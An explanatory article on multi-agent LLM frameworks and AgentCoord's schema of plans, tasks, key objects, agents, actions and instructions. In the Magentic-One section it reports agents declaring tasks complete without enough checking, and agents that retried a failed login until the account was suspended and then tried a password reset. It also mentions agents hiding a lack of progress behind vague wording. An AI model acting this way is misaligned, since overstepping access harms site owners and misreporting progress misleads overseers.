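# The common structure of LLM multi-agent frameworks: plans, tasks, key objects, agents, actions and instructions

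## Language-model agents and the frameworks that coordinate them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text as input and produces text in response. An LLM agent is a program that runs an LLM in a loop. At each step, the model processes its context (the text it has received so far), selects an action, and carries it out by writing text or calling a tool. In a multi-agent system, several agents work toward one goal. A multi-agent framework is a software library for building and running such systems. Many of the well-known frameworks appeared in 2023, including CAMEL, MetaGPT, AutoGen, AgentVerse and CrewAI. Their terms and much of their design differ, but most of them coordinate agents using elements from the same small set.

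### How one agent works

CAMEL-AI, the research community that maintains CAMEL, gives a short example in its code repository. A developer equips an agent with a model and one tool, a function that searches the web through DuckDuckGo, and asks it for the address of the CAMEL repository. In a typical run, the program first sends the model the question and a description of the search function. The model cannot search the web itself, so it writes a tool call, a short structured message with the name of a function and the values to pass to it, in this case a search phrase. The program runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then finds the address in the results and writes an answer. Because this reply contains no tool call, the loop ends. If the search had turned up nothing useful, the model could have written another tool call with a different phrase.

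The "decision" in this loop is the text that the model writes at each turn. Developers influence it mainly through the system prompt, which is text at the start of the context that sets out the agent's role and rules. In an example that Microsoft (2026) published with its current framework, two agents share one model. The first agent's system prompt begins "You are a concise copywriter" and includes an instruction to write a single marketing sentence. The second agent's prompt contains an instruction to give brief feedback on the previous message. The code for the two agents differs only in their names and these prompts.

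### Why several agents, and why a framework

In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons for dividing work among agents. Models trained for chat can use feedback, so one agent can check and correct another. A single model behaves differently under different prompts and settings, so a developer can set it up as several specialist agents and combine them. Models also handle a complex task better when it is broken into smaller parts, and conversation between agents is a convenient way to divide the work and combine the results.

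Early measurements only partly supported this. *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) compared a plain model reasoning step by step, a single agent following the framework's full procedure, and a group of agents following the same procedure. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, GPT-4 solved 83.5% as a plain model, 87.2% as a single agent and 89.0% as a group. The gain from the procedure was therefore about twice the gain from the additional agents, which amounted to about three problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the GPT-4 group scored 95.2%, the same as the plain model. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the group did worse than the single agent (80.8% against 82.4%). Chen and colleagues traced roughly a tenth of the errors on this set to agents that abandoned a correct answer after another agent wrongly criticized it.

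The group looked far stronger on ten tasks that each required at least two tools, completing nine while a single agent of a standard design completed three. But the single agent ran outside the AgentVerse procedure, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from using more agents and how much from the procedure. All these figures also come from 2023 models, which today's models far surpass. Microsoft's current documentation recommends a single agent for open-ended tasks, a fixed workflow where several agents or functions must coordinate, and an ordinary function, with no agent, wherever a developer can write one.

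A developer who builds a multi-agent system directly on a bare model has to write a good deal of code first. The model takes text and returns text. It does not run tools, and it has no record of earlier exchanges unless a program sends them again. According to Microsoft's documentation, a framework adds connections to models from different companies, sessions that carry state from one turn to the next, memory, access to tools, and middleware, which is code that intercepts an agent's actions, for example to log or block them. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), by the engineer Evan Mattson, also lists the coordination work that many multi-agent applications otherwise repeat: choosing the next agent, carrying state between turns, detecting stalls and deciding when the job is finished.

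### Five frameworks

**CAMEL.** Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) wanted chat models to complete tasks without a person guiding every turn of the conversation. In *CAMEL*, they used role-playing, where two agents take on different roles and work through a shared task by talking to each other. In one demonstration, agents playing a Python programmer and a stock trader develop a trading bot. The prompts that start the conversation must keep the agents on task and consistent with what the human intended, a technique Li and colleagues call inception prompting. The purpose was as much scientific as practical, since the conversations provide data on how agents cooperate.

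*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge et al., 2023) simulates a software company that turns a user's requirements into a program. Its agents act as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer. They work in an order taken from standard operating procedures, the written routines that human organisations use to divide up a job. The agents exchange documents and diagrams in set formats instead of chatting. Hong and colleagues compare unrestricted conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message degrades as it passes along, and give an example of wasted conversation in which two agents greet each other and ask about lunch.

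Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research and three universities designed AutoGen so that developers program an application as a conversation between agents. A developer first defines the agents, each of which can use a model, tools, human input or a combination of these, and then programs how they respond to one another. By default, an agent that receives a message replies to the sender automatically until a stopping condition is met. In the simplest arrangement, an assistant agent writes code, and a "user proxy" agent, which stands in for the person, runs it and sends back the result.

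**AgentVerse.** Chen and colleagues modeled their framework on how human groups solve problems. It repeats four stages. A recruiter agent writes descriptions of the experts needed for the goal, the experts discuss what to do, agents carry out the decision, and an evaluator (a person or another agent) compares the outcome with the goal. If the outcome falls short, the evaluator's feedback goes to the recruiter, which can change the group for the next round. The project page, OpenBMB's *AgentVerse* (2023), also describes a simulation mode for observing agents, with examples such as a classroom of one professor and eight students.

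**CrewAI** began as an open-source project rather than a research paper. The engineer João Moura released it in late 2023. A developer assembles a crew of agents, each with a role, a goal and a backstory, and gives it a list of tasks. In the sample project on CrewAI's package page, a researcher gathers ten points about a topic and a reporting analyst expands them into a report. The tasks can run one after another or under a manager agent that delegates the work and checks the results. CrewAI's developers argue on the same page that AutoGen has no inherent concept of process and leaves the programmer to supply one. Their description of this competitor is accurate, though in the AutoGen paper Wu and colleagues present the lack of a separate module for controlling the conversation as an advantage.

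### Where the projects stand in late 2026

CrewAI's free, open-source package has reached version 1.15.37, and the company also sells a suite for monitoring and managing agents in large organisations. CAMEL has expanded from two agents to simulations of up to a million. Its community hopes to use these to find "scaling laws", regularities in how the behaviour of agent systems changes with their size. CAMEL-AI (2026) released version 0.2.90 on 22 March, and a software directory, MeshKore's *camel* (2026), recorded activity in the repository as late as 12 June.

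In November 2024, Microsoft's *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion* (2024) still promised active work on AutoGen 0.2 and presented a redesigned version 0.4. On 1 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced Microsoft Agent Framework, which merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's toolkit for connecting language models to business software. Microsoft said developers had asked for AutoGen's ways of coordinating agents together with Semantic Kernel's stability and monitoring. It also said the new framework did not replace the older two, but its documentation now calls the framework their "direct successor", made by the same teams.

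Support for AutoGen has also changed. At the time of the merger, VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* quoted a promise of continued bug fixes and security patches. The README of Microsoft's *AutoGen* now opens with a notice that the project is in maintenance mode, will receive no new features, and is managed by the community. The notice directs new users to Agent Framework.

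Version 1.0 of Agent Framework came out on 3 April 2026 for Python and Microsoft's .NET platform, with tools that analyse existing AutoGen code and plan its migration. The Python package for coordinating agents also reached 1.0 in July. By 13 November, the Python edition was at version 1.26.0, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Most individual agents need only light changes when an AutoGen user moves to the new framework, but coordination changes more. The framework combines AutoGen's various ways of arranging a conversation into a single "workflow", a graph in which the developer can specify which step leads to which. Conversation once served as the whole program, but group chat is now one of five ready-made patterns. The others are sequential work, concurrent work, handoff from one agent to another, and "magentic" orchestration, in which a manager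 agent makes a plan and assigns the parts.

MetaGPT's developers have put their effort into a commercial product. According to Cheng's *From MetaGPT to Atoms*, DeepWisdom, the Shenzhen company behind the framework, released MetaGPT in June 2023, launched an app-building service called MGX in February 2025, and relaunched that service as Atoms on 13 January 2026. On the Atoms website, the company describes the product as built on MetaGPT. Development of the open-source framework has slowed. In May 2026, the tracking-site page *Is FoundationAgents/MetaGPT still actively maintained?* (beam, 2026) dated the latest code change to 21 January and classed the project as "dying", although more than 68,000 GitHub users had starred it.

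AgentVerse has been dormant for longer. PT-Edge (2026) and MeshKore's *AgentVerse* (2026) both date the last activity in its still-public repository to 9 September 2024. AgentVerse now matters more for its published design than for its software.

### Code and natural language

*AgentCoord* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sorts frameworks by whether users describe how agents should work together in code or in ordinary prose. In the code-based group, which includes MetaGPT and AgentVerse, the program fixes how tasks are divided, how agents are assigned and how messages flow. In a framework based on natural language, the user writes the coordination strategy as text for a model to interpret. Unlike code, prose requires no programming skill, but it can be ambiguous, and Pan and colleagues found that users often had to add clarifications after the agents had strayed from what was intended.

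AutoGen belongs to both groups. In its group chat mode, a user can describe the collaboration in free-form prose, and a chat manager coordinates the agents accordingly. Even when a developer writes the system in Python, English prompts still control part of its behavior. For instance, the default system prompt of AutoGen's assistant agent includes instructions to correct the code and try again if the last result shows an error, and to reply "TERMINATE" once everything is done. Python code enforces firmer limits, such as the maximum number of automatic replies. Control can also pass between English and code during a run, as when a model responds to an English instruction with a function call, which ordinary code then executes.

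CrewAI blurs the distinction in another way. A new CrewAI project keeps its agents and tasks in files with named fields. A program can enforce some of these fields, such as which agent gets a task and which earlier results come with it. Other fields, such as the task description, contain plain English that only a model can interpret. Microsoft Agent Framework accepts similar files.

Both frameworks also let a developer choose how much of the process to fix in advance. Alongside its more autonomous crews, CrewAI offers "flows", which are event-triggered sequences of coded steps. CrewAI's *Introduction* calls flows the backbone of an application. Microsoft makes a similar distinction between model-led orchestration and workflows that follow fixed business rules.

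A developer can use code, prose or a mixture of the two to describe how agents should collaborate. In each case, the description draws on six elements: a plan, tasks, key objects, agents, actions and instructions.

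## The six elements and how a goal becomes a coordination strategy

Pan and colleagues arrived at the six elements while looking for a better way to write coordination strategies. They interviewed eight people who had coordinated agents in plain language, and found that a strategy could read well and still leave much of the agents' work undefined. In their example, a chemist, a patent agent and a clinical scientist "collaboratively" draft a patent application. The wording doesn't specify who leads or how the three merge their opinions. One agent could write while the other two comment, or each could write a full draft for someone to combine later.

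### Ambiguity and repeated patches

Natural-language frameworks of the time did require some structure. *AutoAgents* (2023), which creates a team of agents to suit the user's goal, has a "Plan Observer" agent that reviews the plan. Its prompt lists what the plan should contain: detailed steps, at least one expert per step, each step's expected output, and the inputs that the next step needs. But the plan is written in prose, even where it describes how the experts on a step work together, so it can easily include a word like "collaboratively".

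An LLM usually fills such a gap with a guess. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define underspecification as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible. To measure how well models guess, they collected 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and left half of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The models did best on formatting requirements. The share of such cases was only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. A rule for merging opinions is conditional, since it matters only when the agents disagree.

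When a requirement was unstated and had to be guessed, accuracy also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as when it was stated. A vague strategy may therefore work for a while and then fail after an unrelated edit.

As the interviewees kept adding clarifications to their strategies, the specifications grew long and began to contradict themselves. This could happen with the patent application. Suppose the agents produce three competing drafts, so the user adds "the patent agent leads". The next draft gets the chemistry wrong, so the user adds "the chemist must approve every claim". Then the chemist keeps rejecting claims and the work stalls, so the user adds "the patent agent has the final say". Each addition responds to a real failure, but the specification now gives both the chemist and the patent agent final authority over the claims.

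Eight interviews are a small sample, but studies of software projects also support the point about length. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, examined 1,262 changed prompts in 243 open-source projects. Additions made up 30.1% of the edits and removals only 8.8%.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in files such as CLAUDE.md, where developers keep standing instructions for coding agents. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Chakrabarti argues that the files grow because adding an instruction is easy, while deleting one safely requires knowing why someone added it. For example, if two instructions both keep answers short, removing either one has no effect, but removing both brings the long answers back. Without a record of the reasons,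 a maintainer would have to test every combination of instructions, and 39 instructions have about 550 billion combinations.

Chakrabarti also tested a remedy, using models as the maintainers. Some maintainers could attach a comment to each instruction explaining the reason for it. Later maintainers could read these comments, but the model carrying out the instructions could not. The prompts maintained this way ended with 1.4% more instructions than a reference set, while those maintained without comments ended with 211.3% more. Both groups of prompts satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements.

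There is less evidence of contradictions. Tafreshipour and colleagues used a model to screen the prompt changes for new inconsistencies, then reviewed the 205 candidates by hand and confirmed 15. One prompt specified chapters that were "not short" and later included "Keep it short!" In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared 386 pairs of matching sections from projects that keep separate instruction files for different coding agents. They found divergent guidance in 16.1% of the pairs. In the location-tracking application Dawarich, for example, agents that follow one file check JavaScript formatting with a tool called Prettier, while those that follow the other must use Biome.

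None of these studies covers strategies for a team of agents, so the finding that such strategies develop contradictions rests mainly on the eight interviews.

### The six elements

Pan and colleagues' remedy was to give every strategy the same structure. With four experts, they surveyed 25 papers on collaboration between LLM agents and seven popular open-source frameworks: AgentVerse, AutoAgents, AutoGen, CAMEL, ChatDev (which, like MetaGPT, simulates a software company), CrewAI and MetaGPT. They looked for concepts that recurred in the descriptions of coordination strategies, and settled on these six:

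- A plan, or "plan outline", is the blueprint for the whole collaboration. It typically breaks the goal into a sequence of tasks that agents carry out one after another.
- A task takes key objects as input and produces one target key object. Its "task process" specifies how the agents complete it together.
- A key object is an important intermediate object in the collaboration.
- An agent is an intelligent entity that can perform actions according to its observations and its instruction.
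- An action is the smallest observable unit of an agent's behavior.
- An instruction is a specification in natural language of what an agent should do or how it should do it.

A plan contains tasks, a task contains actions, and an action carries an instruction. Each task has a team of agents, and each action has one agent from that team.

The definition of a key object is the loosest of the six, because it depends on the word "important". AgentCoord uses the term more precisely than this, for anything that a task takes as input or produces as output. This includes the material that the user supplies at the start and the final result, neither of which is strictly intermediate. A comment that one agent makes on another's draft is an action result that normally stays within its task, so it is not usually a key object.

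Pan and colleagues report no rules for sorting what readers found into categories, and they don't say how often the readers agreed or how many of the papers and frameworks contain each element. By contrast, Shanto and colleagues had two people independently classify 400 instruction files into 16 categories, and reported agreement of 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

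In *FLOWFORGE*, a later paper, Hao, Kang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 43 multi-agent systems using a more explicit method, axial coding, which groups recurring items and relates the groups to one another. They divided workflow design into three levels: task planning, agent assignment and agent optimization. Their planning level corresponds to AgentCoord's plan and tasks. But they place interaction between agents, such as discussion or review, under agent assignment, and reserve the last level for the prompts, tools and data of individual agents. The division into tasks and teams therefore looks fairly robust, while the treatment of what happens inside a team depends more on who designs the scheme.

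Pan and colleagues surveyed seven frameworks, including all five introduced earlier. The elements are therefore expected to fit these five, and the fit does not independently confirm the scheme.

### Three stages from goal to strategy

AgentCoord uses an LLM to fill in the structure. The user supplies a goal *g*, a set of initial key objects *I*, and an "agent board" *AB*, a pool of candidate agents, each with a profile describing its expertise. The system then generates the strategy in three stages, each with its own prompt. In the formulas, LLM(...) stands for a call to the model with the listed items in its context.

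The first stage produces the plan:

*P* = LLM(*g*, *I*, prompt₁)

The prompt gives the model the role of an expert plan designer and instructs it to break the goal into tasks *t*₁, *t*₂, ..., *t*ₙ. Each task has four fields: a short name, a description of the work, a list of input objects, and one output object. The inputs to this formula include the goal and the available material but not the agent board, so the plan may contain a task that suits none of the agents.

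The second stage assigns a team *Aᵢ* to each task *tᵢ*:

*Aᵢ* = LLM(*g*, *tᵢ*, *AB*, prompt₂)

Here the model, in the role of a manager, works out which abilities the task requires, compares them with the agents' profiles and selects some of the agents on the board. An agent can work on several tasks or none.

In the third stage, the model writes the process *Sᵢ* for each task, in the role of a collaboration coordinator:

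*Sᵢ* = LLM(*g*, *tᵢ*, *Aᵢ*, prompt₃)

The process is an ordered list of actions. The fields of an action are the name of the agent, the instruction, the interaction type and the "important input". Pan and colleagues distinguish four interaction types:

- propose: offer something that may contribute to the task
- critique: give feedback on the result of another agent's action
- improve: improve the result of an earlier action
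- finalize: deliver the task's final result on the basis of the earlier actions

The important input lists earlier information that matters for the action, which can include key objects and the results of other agents' actions. Pan and colleagues describe the interaction type and the important input as auxiliary, because an agent's name and an instruction are enough to execute an action. These two fields show how one action relates to the others.

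If each formula is a single call, a plan with four tasks takes nine calls: one for the plan, four for the teams and four for the processes. The third formula includes the task and its team but not the processes for other tasks, so key objects are the only formal link between one task and the next. A user can rewrite a task's whole process without changing the rest of the strategy, as long as the task still produces the same output object.

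Users can intervene at any stage. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the goal is to write a novel about the awakening of artificial intelligence. The user merges two routine tasks at the end of the plan, drafting and editing, and has the model suggest three alternatives for the earlier steps. The user then adds an AI scientist and a poet to the team that chooses the theme. For the final task, the user asks for a process led by the science fiction writer, with another agent helping to review.

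"Takes the lead" is about as vague as "collaboratively", but the model turns the phrase into a list of actions that the user can read before any agent starts work. In the demonstration, the user finds that the new process gives too little weight to the story's vividness and asks for three more versions. The model still has to infer what the user means, as it does with a strategy in plain prose, but here the user sees the interpretation while designing the strategy and can correct it before it affects the result.

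### The patent application, worked through

The following strategy is an invented illustration, not output from AgentCoord. The user's goal is to draft a patent application for a new medicinal compound. The initial key objects are a Lab Notebook, a set of Trial Results and a file of Earlier Patents. The agent board contains the chemist, the patent agent, the clinical scientist and a science journalist. After the first two stages, the plan and its teams might look like this:

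| Task | Content | Input objects | Output object | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check novelty | Compare the compound with those in earlier patents | Lab Notebook, Earlier Patents | Novelty Memo | Chemist, patent agent |
| 2. Assess medical use | Summarize which medical uses the trials support | Trial Results | Evidence Summary | Clinical scientist |
| 3. Draft claims | Write the claims, the numbered statements that define what the patent protects | Lab Notebook, Novelty Memo, Evidence Summary | Claims | Chemist, patent agent, clinical scientist |
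| 4. Write application | Combine the claims with a description of the compound and its use | Lab Notebook, Evidence Summary, Claims | Patent Application | Patent agent, chemist |

The science journalist has no part in any task and drops out.

AgentCoord displays a plan as a bipartite graph, in which every node is either a key object or a task and every line joins a key object to a task. Lines run from each task's inputs to the task, and from the task to its output. In the patent plan, task 1 takes the Lab Notebook and the Earlier Patents and produces the Novelty Memo. On a separate branch, task 2 takes the Trial Results and produces the Evidence Summary. The branches meet at task 3, which takes the Novelty Memo, the Evidence Summary and the Lab Notebook and produces the Claims. Task 4 takes the Claims, the Evidence Summary and the Lab Notebook and produces the Patent Application.

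A user can trace a fault by following the graph's lines backwards. If the finished application overstates the compound's benefits, the error probably entered through the Claims or the Evidence Summary, and the user can check the Trial Results to see whether task 2 misread the data. The Novelty Memo can affect the application only through the Claims. No path connects tasks 1 and 2, so neither needs the other's result.

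Task 3 is the one that the original sentence described as collaborative. Its process might have five actions:

| Action | Agent | Type | Instruction | Important input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patent agent | Propose | Draft one broad claim to the compound, then narrower claims to its preparation and medical use. Avoid anything already known. | Novelty Memo, Evidence Summary |
| 2 | Chemist | Critique | Identify each claim that covers compounds beyond what the lab work supports, and explain why. | Result of action 1, Lab Notebook |
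| 3 | Clinical scientist | Critique | Identify each medical use that the trials do not support, and explain why. | Result of action 1, Evidence Summary |
| 4 | Patent agent | Improve | Revise the claims and correct all errors of fact. Where the critiques conflict, choose the narrower claim and record the disagreement. | Results of actions 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Patent agent | Finalize | Deliver the claims as a numbered list and nothing else. | Result of action 4 |

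### Which ambiguities the fields remove

The output object of task 3 is a single set of claims, so the team cannot deliver three rival drafts. The agent names and interaction types determine who writes first, who comments and who produces the final version. The patent agent is in effect the leader because it proposes, improves and finalizes the claims, although no field specifies a leader.

The important input field specifies what each comment responds to. The clinical scientist responds to the patent agent's draft, not to the chemist's critique, so the two reviews should be independent. How independent they are depends on the software, because the field only marks what is important for an action and does not restrict the agent to that input.

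The structure only partly settles how the agents merge their opinions. The "improve" label on action 4 shows that one agent revises the draft after the critiques, but the rule for revising it, to choose the narrower claim, is in the instruction, which is free text. If the instruction had been "take both critiques into account", the strategy would still have filled every field correctly but left the question from the interviews open. The structure does confine that question to one place, so a user who is unhappy with how the agents resolved a disagreement knows which instruction to rewrite.

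Listing actions also makes conflicts between patches easier to notice. In a prose specification, "The chemist must approve every claim" and "the patent agent has the final say" can sit several paragraphs apart without anyone noticing the conflict. In a list of actions, the user has to decide which agent finalizes the claims, and a second finalize action in the same task would stand out. But an instruction can still contradict itself or the instruction of another action. An action also has no field for the reason behind its instruction, the information that kept prompts short in Chakrabarti's experiment, so an instruction can still grow as it is patched.

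Much of a key object's meaning also remains open. The name "Evidence Summary" doesn't determine whether the summary is organized by trial or by disease, how long it should be, or what counts as adequate support for a medical use. If agents interpret these details differently, the result can fail even when each agent does its own part properly. In *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), two agents wrote different parts of the same piece of code, one preferring lists and the other dictionaries. The combined code passed 58% of tests when the agents had full descriptions, but only 25% when they had little more than the names of the functions.

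AgentCoord has no separate field for output format, whereas Hao and colleagues include one for every subtask. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's engineers say that each agent under their lead agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. AgentCoord users can put all of this into the task description or an instruction, but no empty field prompts them to.

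Adding requirements to a prompt can also make a model less accurate at following them. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could drop by 19%, so a user can't remove all ambiguity by describing every object in full. Dividing the text among actions may help because each agent then has fewer requirements to satisfy at once, but the experiment did not test this.

A clear specification does not guarantee that the agents will follow it. In AgentCoord's user study, results sometimes left out parts that the strategy called for. Similarly, the chemist in task 3 could overlook a page of the Lab Notebook even if the notebook is an important input.

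### Limits of the schema

The plan is a fixed sequence. The graph shows that tasks 1 and 2 of the patent plan could run at the same time, but AgentCoord would still carry them out in order, whereas Hao and colleagues' subtasks can run in parallel. The process within a task is also a finite list, so the patent plan has exactly one round of critique and revision. A user who wants a second round has to add it as further actions, and can't ask for the rounds to continue until the chemist has no more objections. But because the list is finite, the agents can't get stuck in an endless exchange.

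Each task has only one output object. In action 4 of the patent example, the patent agent is supposed to record any disagreement between the reviewers, but action 5 delivers only the claims. The record is lost when the task ends, although the agents who write the application might need it. The user could append it to the Claims, which would no longer be a clean list, or add another task just to produce a Disagreement Log.

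Key objects must be text. This is awkward for a patent on a compound, which would normally include drawings of its chemical structure. Pan and colleagues suggested objects in other media as future work. In their example, an illustrator agent turns a writer agent's story into pictures.

They also acknowledged that AgentCoord supports only static strategies, which users can't adjust while the agents are working. In their example, an agent doing a literature review finds an especially interesting paper. The user may then want one group of agents to discuss it and another to look into its authors, but neither group was part of the plan. The same would happen in the patent example if task 1 turned up an earlier patent on the same compound. The problem would appear in the Novelty Memo, but the agents would still draft claims for a compound that isn't new. The user would have to change the strategy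 and run it again. Some later systems do plan during execution. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes an extension of its coordination language in which an LLM generates a workflow while the system runs, with the same structural guarantees against deadlock as for a workflow written in advance.

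## How plans set the order of work

AgentCoord carries out tasks in the order its plan lists them. Other frameworks fix less of the order in advance, and some have no plan until the agents have started work.

Planning by decomposition is much older than language models. In a hierarchical task network, a technique from the 1970s, people write down in advance how to break large tasks into smaller ones and when each breakdown applies. A planning program then applies these rules until it has only actions that it can execute directly. An LLM can propose a breakdown for almost any goal without such rules, but nothing guarantees that the steps will work. The frameworks handle this in four main ways:

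| Method | What goes in | Who decides what comes next | What comes out | Where it tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure (MetaGPT, CrewAI's sequential process) | A goal and an ordered list of roles or tasks | The developer, before the run | The output of the last task | A late surprise has no route back to an earlier task |
| Manager (CrewAI's hierarchical process, Magentic-One) | A goal, a team and sometimes a list of tasks | A manager agent, during the run | A result that the manager accepts | The manager misjudges the team's progress |
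| Conversation (AutoGen) | An opening message and a set of agents | Reply rules, or a model that picks the next speaker | A transcript that contains the result | Agents repeat themselves or skip a step |
| Repeated cycle (AgentVerse) | A goal and the current state of the work | An evaluator, after each round | A new state and written feedback | The feedback is wrong or incomplete |

### Procedures fixed in advance

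MetaGPT handles every request with the same plan, a software-company procedure that Hong and colleagues built into it. The product manager turns the request into requirements, and the architect designs the files, data structures and interfaces to meet them. The project manager then divides up the work, the engineer writes the code, and the quality-assurance engineer writes tests for it.

An agent starts once it has received everything it depends on, so no agent has to work out whose turn it is. For example, the architect waits for the requirements, and the engineer waits for the design. The agents work in a simple sequence because each role needs the work of the one before.

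The procedure does contain one loop, in which the engineer writes and runs tests, fixes the code when a test fails, and tries again up to three times. Hong and colleagues added it because agents in early versions of MetaGPT reviewed the code by reading it and overlooked errors. The loop raised the share of problems solved on MBPP, a set of 427 short Python tasks, by 5.4 percentage points. But it changes only the code, so if a test fails because the architect misread the requirements, the engineer can patch the program three times without correcting the faulty design.

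In CrewAI's sequential process, the developer writes the procedure as a list of tasks. According to the documentation page *Processes*, the program runs the tasks in the order listed, and each task's output serves as context for the next. The developer can also set which outputs a task receives. In the patent plan, the developer could list tasks 1 and 2 as context for task 3, so that the agents who draft the claims have both the Novelty Memo and the Evidence Summary.

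A fixed procedure uses no model calls to decide what to do next, and the developer can tell in advance which steps will run. But the developer has to know the right steps before the work begins.

### Managers that delegate during the run

In CrewAI's hierarchical process, the developer still lists the tasks, but a manager agent assigns them according to the agents' abilities and judges whether each one is complete. The developer can define this manager like any other agent or name a model from which CrewAI creates it. The tasks still follow a logical order, according to CrewAI's *Hierarchical Process*, so the manager mostly decides who does the work and whether to accept it. In 2024, CrewAI also planned a "consensual" process, in which the agents would decide together how to carry out tasks, but the current documentation lists only the other two.

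In Magentic-One, the manager writes the plan. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of agents that Microsoft researchers built on AutoGen for open-ended work with websites and files. The manager, called the Orchestrator, directs four other agents. One browses the web, one reads files, one writes code, and one runs the code without using a model.

The Orchestrator keeps two written records, or ledgers. The task ledger contains facts, guesses and the plan. The Orchestrator sorts the facts into those it already has, those an agent must look up and those an agent must work out. For example, one test question asks which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The birthplaces would be facts to look up, and the farthest pair would be a fact to work out. The Orchestrator can also record birthplaces that the model gives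 without looking them up, marked as guesses. It then uses the ledger and a description of each agent to write a plan in ordinary prose that assigns an agent to every step.

The progress ledger covers the step at hand. Before each step, the Orchestrator fills it in by answering five questions:

- Is the whole request complete?
- Is the team going in circles?
- Is the work moving forward?
- Which agent should act next?
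- What should the Orchestrator tell or ask that agent?

If the team is going in circles or has stopped making progress, a counter goes up by one. In these experiments, the Orchestrator continued to the next step while the counter was at two or less. Above two, it reviewed what had gone wrong and what it had learned, updated the task ledger and wrote a new plan. The program also cleared every agent's context, so the new attempt began from the ledger instead of a long record of failures. Between resets, neither the Orchestrator nor the other agents have to follow the plan exactly.

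The counter is only as reliable as the Orchestrator's answers. Fourney and colleagues used GPT-4o to label problems in the team's logs. The most common problem was agents repeating actions that did not help, such as the same failed web search. The second most common was the team marking tasks as complete without enough checking. During development, a configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password.

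This way of working was also slow and expensive with 2024 models. Most problems took dozens of model calls, and a single task could take tens of minutes and cost several dollars.

The "magentic" pattern in Microsoft Agent Framework follows the same design but lets the developer limit how long a misjudged run can continue. An example from Microsoft allows ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user and the Orchestrator first agree on a plan. The progress ledger then includes a question about whether to replan, and the user must approve any new plan.

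Magentic-One's plan is prose, which leaves room for vague entries. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) presents a mathematical research system with a stricter task ledger. Each entry has an ID, a description, an owner and a status, and software checks that these fields are complete and consistent. This is meant to stop agents from hiding a lack of progress behind vague language. An agent can still do a task badly and mark it as finished, but the entry must name who was responsible.

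### Conversation without a written plan

With AutoGen's automatic replies, the order of work depends on who sends a message to whom, so no plan or manager is needed. A developer can replace the function that generates an agent's replies, for example to make the agent consult a third agent before it answers the sender.

Wu and colleagues used such rules to build a system that answers questions about supply chains. A Commander agent requests code from a Writer agent and passes it to a Safeguard agent. If the Safeguard finds the code safe, the Commander runs it. If the Safeguard objects or the code fails, the Commander sends the problem back to the Writer. The system follows a procedure with a branch and a loop, although no plan lists the steps. A developer has to read the agents' reply rules to find out what happens after an objection.

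AutoGen can run more than two agents in a group chat. The chat's manager repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's reply and broadcasts it to the other agents. A model chooses each speaker based on the conversation so far. In a pilot with 12 handmade tasks, Wu and colleagues compared two prompts for this choice. A role-play prompt often led to more successful runs and fewer model calls than a task-only prompt, because the model took more account of the conversation and the agents' roles.

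Magentic-One's Orchestrator also selects the next speaker, so Fourney and colleagues could test how much its other functions contribute. They replaced it with AutoGen's group chat and ran both versions on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require several steps and tools. Performance dropped by 31% with the group chat. This is fairly direct evidence that a manager needs to do more than pick speakers, at least with GPT-4o. But the group chat version lacked the ledgers, the plan, the checks for progress and loops, and the explicit instructions to agents, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

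A conversation between agents can get stuck in a loop if nothing checks for repetition. Wu and colleagues had one agent suggest actions in a text-based simulation of household tasks while another carried them out, and the pair sometimes repeated the same mistake. The researchers then added a third agent that supplied a piece of common sense at early signs of repetition, such as that you must find an object before you can examine it. This worked because the researchers already knew what kind of knowledge the agents lacked, and it improved performance by about 15% on average across 134 tasks.

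### A repeated cycle

AgentVerse puts the check at the end of a round. Chen and colleagues describe its four stages as a Markov decision process, a model of decisions over time in which the next state depends on the current state and the chosen action. A round begins with a goal *g* and the current state, *s*_old.

Once the recruiter has chosen the experts, they settle on a decision *A*, which contains the actions to carry out. In a "horizontal" discussion, every agent contributes a decision and a function combines them, for example by summarizing. In a "vertical" discussion, one agent proposes a solution and revises it until the reviewers agree or it reaches a set number of revisions. Chen and colleagues prefer the horizontal form for consulting and tool use, and the vertical form for mathematics and software, where the group needs a single refined answer.

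Next, the agents carry out the decision, which changes the state:

*s*_new = *T*(*s*_old, *A*)

Finally, the evaluator compares the new state with the goal and gives feedback *r*:

*r* = *R*(*s*_new, *g*)

If the goal is a calculator program, the old state might be a first draft of the code, and the decision might be to add keyboard input. *T* stands for what happens when the agents edit the code, and the new state is the edited version. The feedback might be that the program still crashes when a user divides by zero.

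In most uses of a Markov decision process, the reward function *R* returns a number, and an algorithm looks for actions that maximize the total. In AgentVerse, *R* returns text, which can explain what to fix but has to be interpreted by another model. The formulas don't include a method for finding the best decision.

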